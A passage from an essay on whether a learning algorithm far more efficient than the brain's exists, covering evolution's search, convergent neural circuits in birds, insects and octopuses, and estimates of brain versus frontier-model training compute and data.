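Byrnes used the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as an example of something that exists but takes people a very long time to find. Nobody had found it, even though doing so would have brought a million dollars and lasting fame. He imagined someone replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, and answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily." He added that the proof needn't be extraordinarily complicated, since many proofs look elegant once found.

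On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers, which accepted every step. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a version people could read, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages.

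The only known proof is extremely intricate, so Byrnes's hope of an elegant one has no support yet, though it could still turn out to be partly right. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge started with a simpler kind of mathematics, then moved to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof's length may come mostly from working out every detail for a machine. Mathematicians simplified the 3-SAT result within days, but this proof is on a very different scale.

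An earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis is a good example of a search with low coverage. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude try, and none of the 650 ideas it generated worked. These ideas all came from one model in one session, so they were far from being 650 independent attempts. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and produced only a partial result, but three months later there was a proof.

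AI systems can now search for learning algorithms too, and they can score each idea automatically with a training run, much as they can check a proof with Lean. If they search on a large scale for several years and find no algorithm that needs far less compute, that will be stronger evidence that none exists than most earlier failures were. The score is less reliable than a proof check, though, because an idea that would work in a long training run can do badly in a short one.

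### How often algorithms improve suddenly

People remember 3-SAT and matrix multiplication because the results were surprising. Counting only cases like these would greatly exaggerate how often a failed search has missed something. OpenAI's October release covered 372 open problems, but *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) points out that the model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

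The same release also included a case in which decades of failure had correctly suggested that no better algorithm was possible. The problem, called Max-Cut, is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast algorithm from the mid-1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum, and nobody has found one that guarantees more. OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture implies that no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

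*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson, gives a more representative picture. It covers the history of algorithms for 113 problems, collected from textbooks and research papers. For about half the problems, the algorithms improved little or not at all after the first one. For 14%, they improved enough to change what people could use them for. Progress tended to come in large, infrequent steps.

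Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that in areas such as chess, factoring and machine learning, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small improvements that accumulated fairly smoothly. Progress looks more sudden in Sherry and Thompson's record because they tracked theoretical guarantees, which change only when someone proves something new. Grace mostly tracked the performance of whole programs, which programmers can improve in hundreds of small ways between theoretical breakthroughs. Training a large language model is more like Grace's programs, which makes a sudden thousandfold gain less likely than Sherry and Thompson's record alone would suggest.

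The 14% is also a poor estimate of p. It includes only improvements that people have found, so the share of problems for which a far better algorithm exists is at least as high and may be much higher. But many of these histories begin with a crude first attempt, which is easy to beat by a wide margin. Neural networks have already had decades of improvement, so the easiest large gains may be gone.

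## What evolution searched and what it converged on

Cannell counts evolution as one of two searches that would probably have found a much better learning algorithm if one existed. But evolution could only reach certain designs, so it may not have covered the possibilities much better than seventy years of research, even though it ran for hundreds of millions of years. Separate lineages may also have evolved similar behaviour without evolving the same way of learning.

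Evolution's record matters most for Yudkowsky's claim that something far better than the brain is possible. It can't count against Byrnes's view in the same way, because he thinks evolution found the algorithm but people haven't.

### A search by small useful steps

Animals vary because copying errors (mutations) change their DNA and sexual reproduction shuffles it. Genetic variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring become more common. The process resembles a programmer making random changes to a program and keeping whatever works, though "search" is a figure of speech because evolution has no aim.

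Evolution changes brains indirectly, through changes to the genome. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI means transformative AI), describes evolution as a search over compact genomes that code for large brains. A genome sets the rules for how a brain grows and how experience changes it, and each animal's life tests those rules. Evolution therefore tested learning algorithms, among many other things.

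Each test gives very little information, since the number of offspring an animal leaves depends on weather, disease and luck as well as its genes. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation giving its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Usually it disappears by chance while it is still rare.

Evolution is much worse at finding designs that need several changes at once. In people, a given letter of DNA mutates in very roughly one birth in 10^8, so five given letters would all mutate in the same birth about once in 10^40 births. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. So if a better brain needed five changes that were each harmful on their own, it might never have appeared. Harmless mutations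 can persist by chance and combine later, so evolution can find some designs whose intermediate steps aren't useful, but not designs that need a long series of such steps.

Evolution can get stuck with a flawed design, as it has with the vertebrate eye. The eye's nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has its fibres behind these cells and has no blind spot. *Conservation of cis-regulatory codes over half a billion years* (Morshedian, Fain and colleagues, 2025) compared the retinas of lampreys, fish, birds and mammals. All have the same six major classes of cell, which date from the first vertebrates. The blind spot does little harm, so there was never much pressure to remove it, and a half-reversed retina would probably have been worse than either complete design. Brains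 could be stuck with an inferior way of learning for the same reasons.

### The computation in all those brains

Cotra estimated how much computation evolution used, as a guide to what AI might need if human methods were no better than natural selection. The calculation has four steps:

1. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 animals were alive at any moment, and the typical one was as small as a nematode worm.
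3. A nematode's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, so all of them together performed 10^25.
4. Over the whole period, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

At this rate, evolution used as much computation every ten seconds as one of the largest AI training runs of 2025. A million such runs would match about four months of evolution. If researchers have repeated much of evolution's search, as Cannell argues, their search must have been far more efficient.

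The estimate counts only the computation that nervous systems did. It leaves out bodies, surroundings and the chemistry of DNA, which Cotra thought might take more compute to simulate than the neurons of very simple animals. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, Nuño Sempere objects to treating 10^41 as an upper bound, because simulating evolution would also require simulating a world. Cotra herself gave about a 10% chance that AI built with the methods of 2020 would need more than 10^41.

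Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate from the number of neurons in all living animals, about 10^25. They concluded that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (The figures they list for the low end multiply to about 10^34 FLOP/s, not 10^31.) They thought engineers could avoid much of this computation, for example by leaving out the arms race between parasites and immune systems and not repeating mutations that have always been lethal. The reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they had no good way to tell which.

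Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of Cotra's figure. Jennifer Lin objected that the figure leaves out the search for a suitable architecture. Including that search would raise it. Marius Hobbhahn argued that evolutionary methods are inefficient, which would lower the figure.

Even if the total is correct, it is a misleading measure of how widely evolution searched. It measures the computation animals did while they lived, not how many different learning algorithms evolution tried. Most of those 10^21 animals were nearly identical to their neighbours, and running one program on a billion computers tests only one program. Nearly all the computation also took place in nervous systems too small for anything like human learning.

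Evolution tested far fewer large brains. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under 10 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s per individual, the human lineage performed at most about 2 × 10^36 FLOP after it split from chimpanzees 6 million years ago. That is a fifty-thousandth of Cotra's total. With a new generation every 20 years, the lineage included at most 3 trillion individuals, most of whom had small variations on the same brain.

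### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

If evolution tried few designs in any one lineage, similar results in separate lineages would be better evidence that it had found something special. Birds are the best case to check, because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago, yet ravens plan ahead and crows make tools. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says a bird with a 10-gram brain can do pretty much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

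By weight, that makes the bird's brain 40 times as efficient. Most of the difference disappears when we count neurons instead, because birds pack them much more tightly. A raven has perhaps 1.2 billion in its pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and a chimpanzee has about six times as many in its cortex. If the two animals are equally intelligent, their brains differ in efficiency by less than a factor of ten. That is consistent with both being close to the same limit, but also with both having inherited the same algorithm.

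Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether mammals and birds inherited the circuits of the pallium from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. A mammal's pallium consists mainly of the six-layered neocortex, while a bird's consists of clusters of neurons, the largest of which form the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Harvey Karten found that circuits in the DVR resemble those in the neocortex and concluded that both came from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they evolved separately. Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined both the adult circuits and how they develop.

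*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues) compared chicks, geckos and mice. In all three, some neurons receive signals from the senses, others combine them, and others send the results out of the pallium. The team injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons born at that time keep the label, so the team could later see where they had ended up.

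In the chick's DVR, the neurons that receive sensory signals form first, but in the mouse's cortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse's cortex combine signals, while the last to form in the chick's DVR take no part in the circuit. A single mouse stem cell can produce every kind of excitatory neuron (one that makes other neurons more likely to fire) in the cortical circuit. A chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell, in different places, to produce the excitatory neurons in its circuit. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mammalian order and another that forms in the bird order.

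In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) recorded which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens, and compared them with cells from lizards and mice. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron (the kind that quietens others) had a clear match in the mouse. Most excitatory neurons outside the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had diverged. The neurons that receive sensory signals in the chicken's DVR most resembled neurons from the mouse's smell cortex, rather than the neocortical neurons that do the same job. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that the same circuits can be built from different cell types.

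Convergence also occurred within the chicken's own brain. Neurons in two regions that grow from different parts of the embryo had almost the same genes active in the adult. When the team compared matching cell types from the two regions, it found no significant difference in which stretches of DNA were open for use. Cells can therefore become alike because they do similar work, so a close resemblance between two species doesn't prove that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

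In the third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used neural networks to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when genes switch on. They report that the enhancer codes for inhibitory neurons are very similar in birds and mammals. The similarity varies among excitatory neurons, and one group in birds is closest to the neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

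Convergence is the best explanation for the layout of the circuits, but birds and mammals inherited many of the parts from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favour convergence but acknowledge that they can't rule out a common origin. The part of the brain that relays signals from the eyes may also be very old. *Multimodality in the Collicular Pathway* cites recent work suggesting that lampreys, whose ancestors split from ours around 500 million years ago, have an early version of the mammalian relay.

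None of the three papers tested how the circuits learn. Gene activity identifies a cell, and a chemical label shows when it formed, but neither reveals the rule by which its connections change. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues simulated the growth of both circuits as random networks and got similar patterns of spontaneous activity, but the simulated networks didn't learn anything. The resemblance may also not extend to the areas that matter most for intelligence. According to *Conscious birds*, the layers, columns and repeated circuits that make part of a bird's pallium look like cortex occur only in sensory areas.

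### Learning in insects and octopuses

The last common ancestor of people, insects and octopuses was a small wormlike animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. Insects and octopuses each later evolved a special structure for learning. Both structures spread incoming signals over a much larger number of small neurons and then gather the results into far fewer outputs. The human cerebellum, which helps fine-tune movement, has the same general layout. The counts below are approximate.

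| Structure | Inputs | Small neurons | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, mushroom body (one side) | 150 | 2,000 | 34 |
| Octopus, vertical lobe | 1.8 million | 25 million | 65,000 |
| Human, cerebellum | 200 million | 70 billion | 15 million |

Biologists understand the fly's version best. Each small neuron receives signals from a nearly random handful of inputs, and each smell makes only a few of these neurons fire, so different smells activate mostly different neurons. When the fly gets sugar or an electric shock, other neurons release dopamine, which weakens the connections from small neurons that were just active to nearby output neurons. A shock weakens connections that would have made the fly approach, so the fly later avoids the smell that came before the shock.

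Mammals also use dopamine to change connections according to reward, mainly in the striatum, a region below the cortex. Their dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. This is the error signal in temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists published in 1988, about a decade before neuroscientists recognised the same signal in monkeys. This match is the best evidence for Cannell's view that evolution and engineers found the same learning rule. The two searches weren't fully independent, because the computer scientists had drawn on psychologists' theories of animal learning. Flies share some of these features, but it is less clear that their dopamine neurons compare rewards with expectations.

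Other animals use different signals. In honeybees, activating a single neuron that releases octopamine, a chemical that vertebrates hardly use, can replace sugar as a reward in training. Octopuses that lose the vertical lobe still move and feed normally but learn poorly. Repeated activity strengthens connections in this lobe for a long time, as it does in the mammalian hippocampus, but through different molecules. Serotonin also strengthens these connections and may serve some of the functions that dopamine serves in flies, though researchers know far less about reward in octopuses.

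### Only a shared learning rule would support the argument directly

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar algorithm. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people by methods that don't carry over to other tasks. Octopuses or crows might also use methods that wouldn't work in a larger brain. Similar neurons are weak evidence too, because the common ancestor of octopuses, crows and humans already had neurons, synapses and probably dopamine. A similar circuit layout is stronger evidence, but circuits with the same layout can learn in several ways. A transformer's layout, for instance, doesn't determine whether a developer trains it by gradient descent.

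Flies and mammals appear to share a rule that strengthens or weakens a connection according to reward, but this rule leaves out the hardest part of learning. In the fly, the connections that change are one step from the output, so it is fairly obvious which of them caused a mistake. Learning in a deep network also requires working out how connections many layers back contributed to the error, which is done in artificial networks by backpropagation. Evolution may have converged on its own solution, but biologists haven't yet found one in any lineage, so they can't compare solutions across lineages.

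Engineers have also tried the layout in the table, spreading the inputs over many fixed random units and training only the final connections. This is fast and works well on easy problems, but on hard ones, such as recognising objects in photographs, it does much worse than training every layer with backpropagation. So at least one design that evolved repeatedly is not the best one for a computer.

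### Limits that every brain shares

All these animals' brains are made of cells, which have limits that computers don't. Neurons send signals slowly, and synapses respond only to what reaches them, whereas backpropagation requires information about the strength of distant connections. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues speculate that the circuits of birds and mammals became alike because both had to be efficient under the same physical rules. If they are right, the convergence is evidence about the best design for neurons, which may not be the best algorithm for a chip.

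A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position in an image, so once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect edges everywhere. A visual cortex has separate synapses for each part of the visual field and no way to copy a newly learned weight between them. Computers can also copy everything a trained network has learned, while each animal has to start with whatever knowledge its genome supplies.

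The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. All three lineages flap their wings, but aeroplanes have fixed wings and separate engines, which work better for heavy, fast aircraft. Evolution can therefore converge on a design that isn't the best for every purpose. Still, aeroplanes didn't cut the energy needed for flight a thousandfold, so freedom from biological limits doesn't guarantee an enormous gain.

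Some of the limits on evolution make its failure to find an algorithm that needs far less compute stronger evidence against one. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. A mutation that let the brain learn equally well with half the activity would have saved up to a tenth of a resting person's energy, a large advantage when food was scarce. Animals that learned from fewer mistakes also lived longer. Natural selection therefore favored learners that needed little computation and little data, and it probably found most of the improvements that neurons could carry out and small steps could reach.

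How much evolution's failure to find a better algorithm lowers the probability that one exists depends on what share of the candidates evolution could have reached. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an algorithm far better than the brain's exists, and that evolution had a 90% chance of finding it if small steps led there and neurons could run it, and no chance otherwise. Evolution's failure then lowers the probability to 22% if 80% of the candidates meet those conditions, but only to 45% if 20% do. Neurons couldn't run most of Yudkowsky's examples, which rely on exact arithmetic and long chains of fast steps.

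### Exceptional people

Exceptional people such as Ramanujan and John von Neumann could have learned better techniques through the ordinary learning procedure, so their abilities don't prove that a better algorithm fits within biological limits. Inherited differences in intelligence come mostly from thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect, which looks more like many small adjustments to one design than a few people having a different algorithm.

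The possible gain is also small compared with a thousandfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate 30 IQ points with a doubling of lifetime compute. By that conversion, someone 75 points above average would match an average person with less than six times as much compute. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million scores that high. Exceptional people are reasonable evidence that evolution left gains of that size unused, but little evidence for much larger ones, though IQ may be a poor measure of what made von Neumann unusual.

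### Luck that observers can't see

The argument so far assumes that evolution is fairly good at producing intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that our own existence is no evidence of this. Even if intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where it appeared. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed to make an observation determine what the observer will see. If evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce the human brain, it was a poor search, and its failure to produce anything better would be only weak evidence that nothing better exists.

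Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all observers. Since all observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, finding it on ours is no evidence of how hard it was to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biology. Shulman and Bostrom say some people may find that conclusion objectionable.

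Evidence from other intelligent animals partly avoids the problem, even under the self-sampling assumption. People needed intelligent ancestors to ask the question, but they didn't need crows or octopuses to be clever. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. If we start with equal odds that it evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second view 100 times as likely as the first. In the same way, clever crows and octopuses are evidence that evolution doesn't need much luck to get from a simple nervous system to complex learning and tool use.

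The escape is only partial because the lineages' common ancestor may already have had some feature that was essential to intelligence and extremely unlikely to evolve. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages with different anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. If the crucial part of the brain's learning algorithm is that old, birds, octopuses and people all inherited it and count as one evolutionary success rather than three.

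The timing of evolution limits how much luck could have been involved. Robin Hanson compares evolution to picking a series of locks by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the people who succeed. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to t^n, so when there are many steps, successes tend to come near the end of the habitable period. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and people appeared with about 1.1 billion left. With seven hard steps, (4.4/5.5)^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early. With a hundred, about one in 5 billion would have.

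The same model makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This supports Byrnes and Cannell's shared belief that the main learning algorithm is much older than our species. It doesn't support Cannell's further claim that hardly anything better exists, because a search may repeatedly get stuck at the same result even when better ones exist.

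The fact that no other animal has reached human intelligence isn't strong evidence of a ceiling either. The first species to develop technology tends to take over the planet, and our species has already driven many others to extinction, including every other kind of human. So observers would usually find that no other species matches their intelligence, even if evolution could easily have produced a second intelligent species a few million years later.

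## How the brain compares with current models in compute and data

Byrnes's existence proof depends on whether a brain learns as much as a leading model with far less compute. To check this, we need to estimate the compute each uses and judge whether they have learned the same amount.

### The computation in one lifetime

Researchers estimate a brain's lifetime compute, the computation it performs from birth to adulthood, by multiplying four numbers, because nobody can count its operations directly. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives ranges for three of them. The fourth is the time spent learning, taken here as 30 years.

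| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP for each spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |
| Seconds in 30 years | 10^9 | 10^9 | 1 |
| Lifetime compute (FLOP) | 10^22 | 10^26 | 10,000 |

The middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. He talked to more than 30 experts, but he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus and that his sample may have leaned towards low figures.

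The firing rate has the best evidence, because spikes use energy and this limits how often neurons can fire. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that neurons firing 1.8 times a second on average would use more energy than the whole brain does. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, perhaps partly because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

The answer depends most on how many FLOP are assumed for each spike. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. A program can imitate that with a single addition. But the effect also rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar assumed that capturing this takes at least 40 FLOP. Carlsmith goes up to 100 FLOP to allow for other details that might matter.

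Whether to count computation at synapses between spikes could matter even more than the choices in the table. The calculation counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, but some brain simulations update every synapse every millisecond, which for a whole brain means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, a lifetime would then take 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, as much as the largest AI training runs.

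Cannell's two rates, 10^14 FLOP/s for the active synapses and 10^16 FLOP/s for all of them, differ for a similar reason. Over 30 years, they add up to 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The lower total is better for estimating how much compute the brain's algorithm needs, and the higher one for estimating how much it would take to imitate the brain with today's methods.

A program that imitates the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires, and the compute this takes depends on how closely it models the neuron. A simple model, which adds up inputs until they reach a threshold, takes up to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 in all. Carlsmith finds it plausible that his range covers these calculations and the changes that occur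 in learning, but he doesn't claim it's clear.

### Memory traffic

Cannell argues that moving data may limit a brain-like AI more than arithmetic does. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, and an RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. If 10^14 spikes pass through synapses each second, and each requires fetching one byte, the card could almost do the arithmetic fast enough but would need 100 times its memory speed.

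Today's networks mostly avoid this problem by working on many pieces of text at once, so the chip fetches a weight once and uses it thousands of times. A brain-like learner that went through the experiences of a single life in order couldn't do that. Developers could run many copies with the same weights side by side, each having different experiences, but then they would be training something less like one person.

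Storage is a problem too. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses would fill the memory of more than 4,000 such cards. Storing the synapses in Eugene Izhikevich's simulation on the scale of a human brain would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had the computer regenerate the wiring at every step instead. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could store what it learns far more compactly, which is one reason he expects a single graphics card to be enough. A total in FLOP doesn't account for any of this, so two learners with the same total could need very different numbers of chips.

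### What leading models use

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest public estimate of training compute of any model. Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database, puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly twice the previous record listed by Epoch AI, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. But about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so another model may have used more.

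These totals include fine-tuning after the main training run. When a developer doesn't publish a figure, Epoch AI estimates it from evidence such as the number of chips and how long they ran. The database makes no adjustment for the precision of each operation, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. This matters for the comparison because Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough for a synapse, while AI developers have often used 16 bits or more.

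Anthropic has reported much lower figures. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

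The table compares both figures with a human lifetime.

| Estimate of a lifetime | FLOP | GPT-6 Astra ÷ lifetime | Model using 10^26 ÷ lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 94,000 | 10,000 |
| Cannell's lower figure, and the most Byrnes allows | 10^23 | 9,400 | 1,000 |
| Middle of Carlsmith's range | 10^24 | 940 | 100 |
| Cannell's higher figure | 10^25 | 94 | 10 |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 9 | 1 |

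Forethought's projection that GPT-6 would be trained with 10^29 FLOP was about 100 times too high. The newer estimate of about 10^27 FLOP reduces the gap between the model's training compute and the 10^24 FLOP a human brain uses in a lifetime from five orders of magnitude to three. That would lower Forethought's estimate of possible software gains from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10. The gap may widen again, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The gap is a compute-equivalent gain only if the model and the human end up equally capable.

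### What each has learned

A leading model can answer detailed questions about medicine, law and chemistry in dozens of languages, which no single person can do. Some of its training compute went into this extra knowledge. If a model could learn what one person knows with 1% of that compute, the 940-fold gap would shrink to about ninefold. Nobody knows the real share, and it may not be possible to separate the compute by subject, since what a model learns from one subject often helps with another.

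The compute in a single human lifetime is too low an estimate of what it takes to produce exceptional abilities. Go schools in East Asia train tens of thousands of children full-time, and almost none of them become world champions. If it takes 10,000 people to produce one champion, their lifetimes add up to 10^28 FLOP, about ten times the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. Those people also learned much more than Go. But someone running the brain's algorithm on computers might likewise have to train many learners to get an outstanding one, although they could then copy it.

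People still seem to be better at learning new things. Forethought argues that current AI needs much more data than a person to learn a new skill, and that what it learns transfers less well to new situations. A model learns how transformers work from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs, while a good student can learn it from a few papers. Forethought therefore expects AI systems that do research to struggle at first with their own inventions, because nobody will have written much about them.

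This disadvantage is smaller when a model has the new material in its context. Given the documentation for unfamiliar software, a leading model can often use the software correctly at once, without any change to its weights. Both the model and the student rely on earlier training to do this. Learning continuously for months, as an employee does in a new job, is a harder test for a model.

### Words, tokens and sights

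A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by age 13. One of the largest published training sets, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, has about 40 trillion tokens, or roughly 30 trillion words, which is about 300,000 times as many.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much information through the eyes as there is in the text used to train language models. The rate he assumed for each fibre of the optic nerve is probably too high. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second, an eighth of his figure.

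With the lower figure, the calculation for the first 12 years runs:

1. Each eye has about a million fibres, which together carry 10^7 bits per second.
2. The eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20%.
3. A child is awake for about 2 × 10^8 seconds, which makes 2.4 × 10^15 bits.
4. Forty trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, make 1.6 × 10^14 bits.

So the child still takes in about 15 times as much information as the text contains. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and many AI models also train on images. A stronger objection, from Byrnes, is that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, so visual data can't be the main reason people need so few words.

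The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a child's supply of words. Entrants train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. On some of the organisers' tests, which cover grammar and basic understanding, the first year's winner beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams arranged the text from easy to hard, but this helped little. In the second year, the organisers found that models trained with more compute tended to score higher, even with the same supply of words.

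These results suggest that ordinary networks can learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. They don't show that the networks learn as a child does. None of the models can use language for as many purposes as a 13-year-old can, and the best early entries trained on the same text far more times than a child hears the same conversation.

### Paying for data with compute

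A developer can make up for a shortage of data in several ways, and nearly all of them use more compute. One is to train a larger network, and the Chinchilla scaling law lets us calculate how much more compute this takes. The table shows the result of starting from the best balance between network size and data, then cutting the data and enlarging the network enough to reach the same loss.

| Data | Network size | Training compute |
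|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 1 |
| A half | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| A quarter | 12 times | 3.1 times |
| An eighth | 12,000 times | 1,500 times |

A larger network can make up for a small reduction in data, but the size needed soon becomes enormous. With less than about 1/8.5 of the data, no network is large enough to reach the same loss, because the part of the loss that depends on data is already too high. The brain's size therefore can't explain a difference of thousands of times in data, if the scaling law holds for brains at all.

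Going over the same data repeatedly can also extend the savings beyond this limit. The methods of Kim and colleagues and of *q0*, described earlier, both used extra training to learn more from a fixed set of text. An AI can also learn from simulated experience. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns to predict what will happen in a video game and uses those predictions to compare possible moves. It also revisits its past play and uses what it has learned since to find better moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. But on one game that requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored about 100 points, compared with 70,000 for the human benchmark.

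Byrnes doubts that such methods make AI a more efficient learner in the sense that matters here. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would still care about the 40 million, because the program would have had to process all of them. He also thinks people mostly stop attending to the outside world while replaying a memory or imagining a chess game, so imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it. That is true of conscious imagination, but the brain may also replay experience unconsciously or during sleep.

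The brain's apparent advantage has two parts, data and compute per token. At Cannell's rate of 10 tokens a second, a brain processes 10^10 tokens in a lifetime. If GPT-6 Astra trained on 40 trillion tokens, as Llama 4 Scout did, it used 4,000 times as many.

| | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^10 | 10^14 | 10^24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, assuming 40 trillion tokens | 4 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 9.4 × 10^26 |

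On these figures, the brain uses about four times as much compute on each token, so its whole advantage comes from needing fewer tokens. If the brain did 10^18 FLOP/s, it would still need only 10^10 tokens, but its total compute would be slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's. People's ability to learn from little data is therefore consistent with a large advantage in compute or with none.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about 7 orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models extrapolated to human level. He has no good explanation for the gap, though much of it comes from the Chinchilla ratio of training data to parameters, under which a brain-sized network would train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

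### Whether evolution pre-trained the brain

Some people think the comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because a newborn has already benefited from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a neural network starts with random weights. If evolution counts as training, the brain has had far more training than any AI.

The genome is far too small to pass on anything like a trained network's weights. Carlsmith cites one measurement that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would hold about 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome does have room for reflexes, a rough layout, settings for the learning rule, and rewards such as the pleasure of eating or of finding something new.

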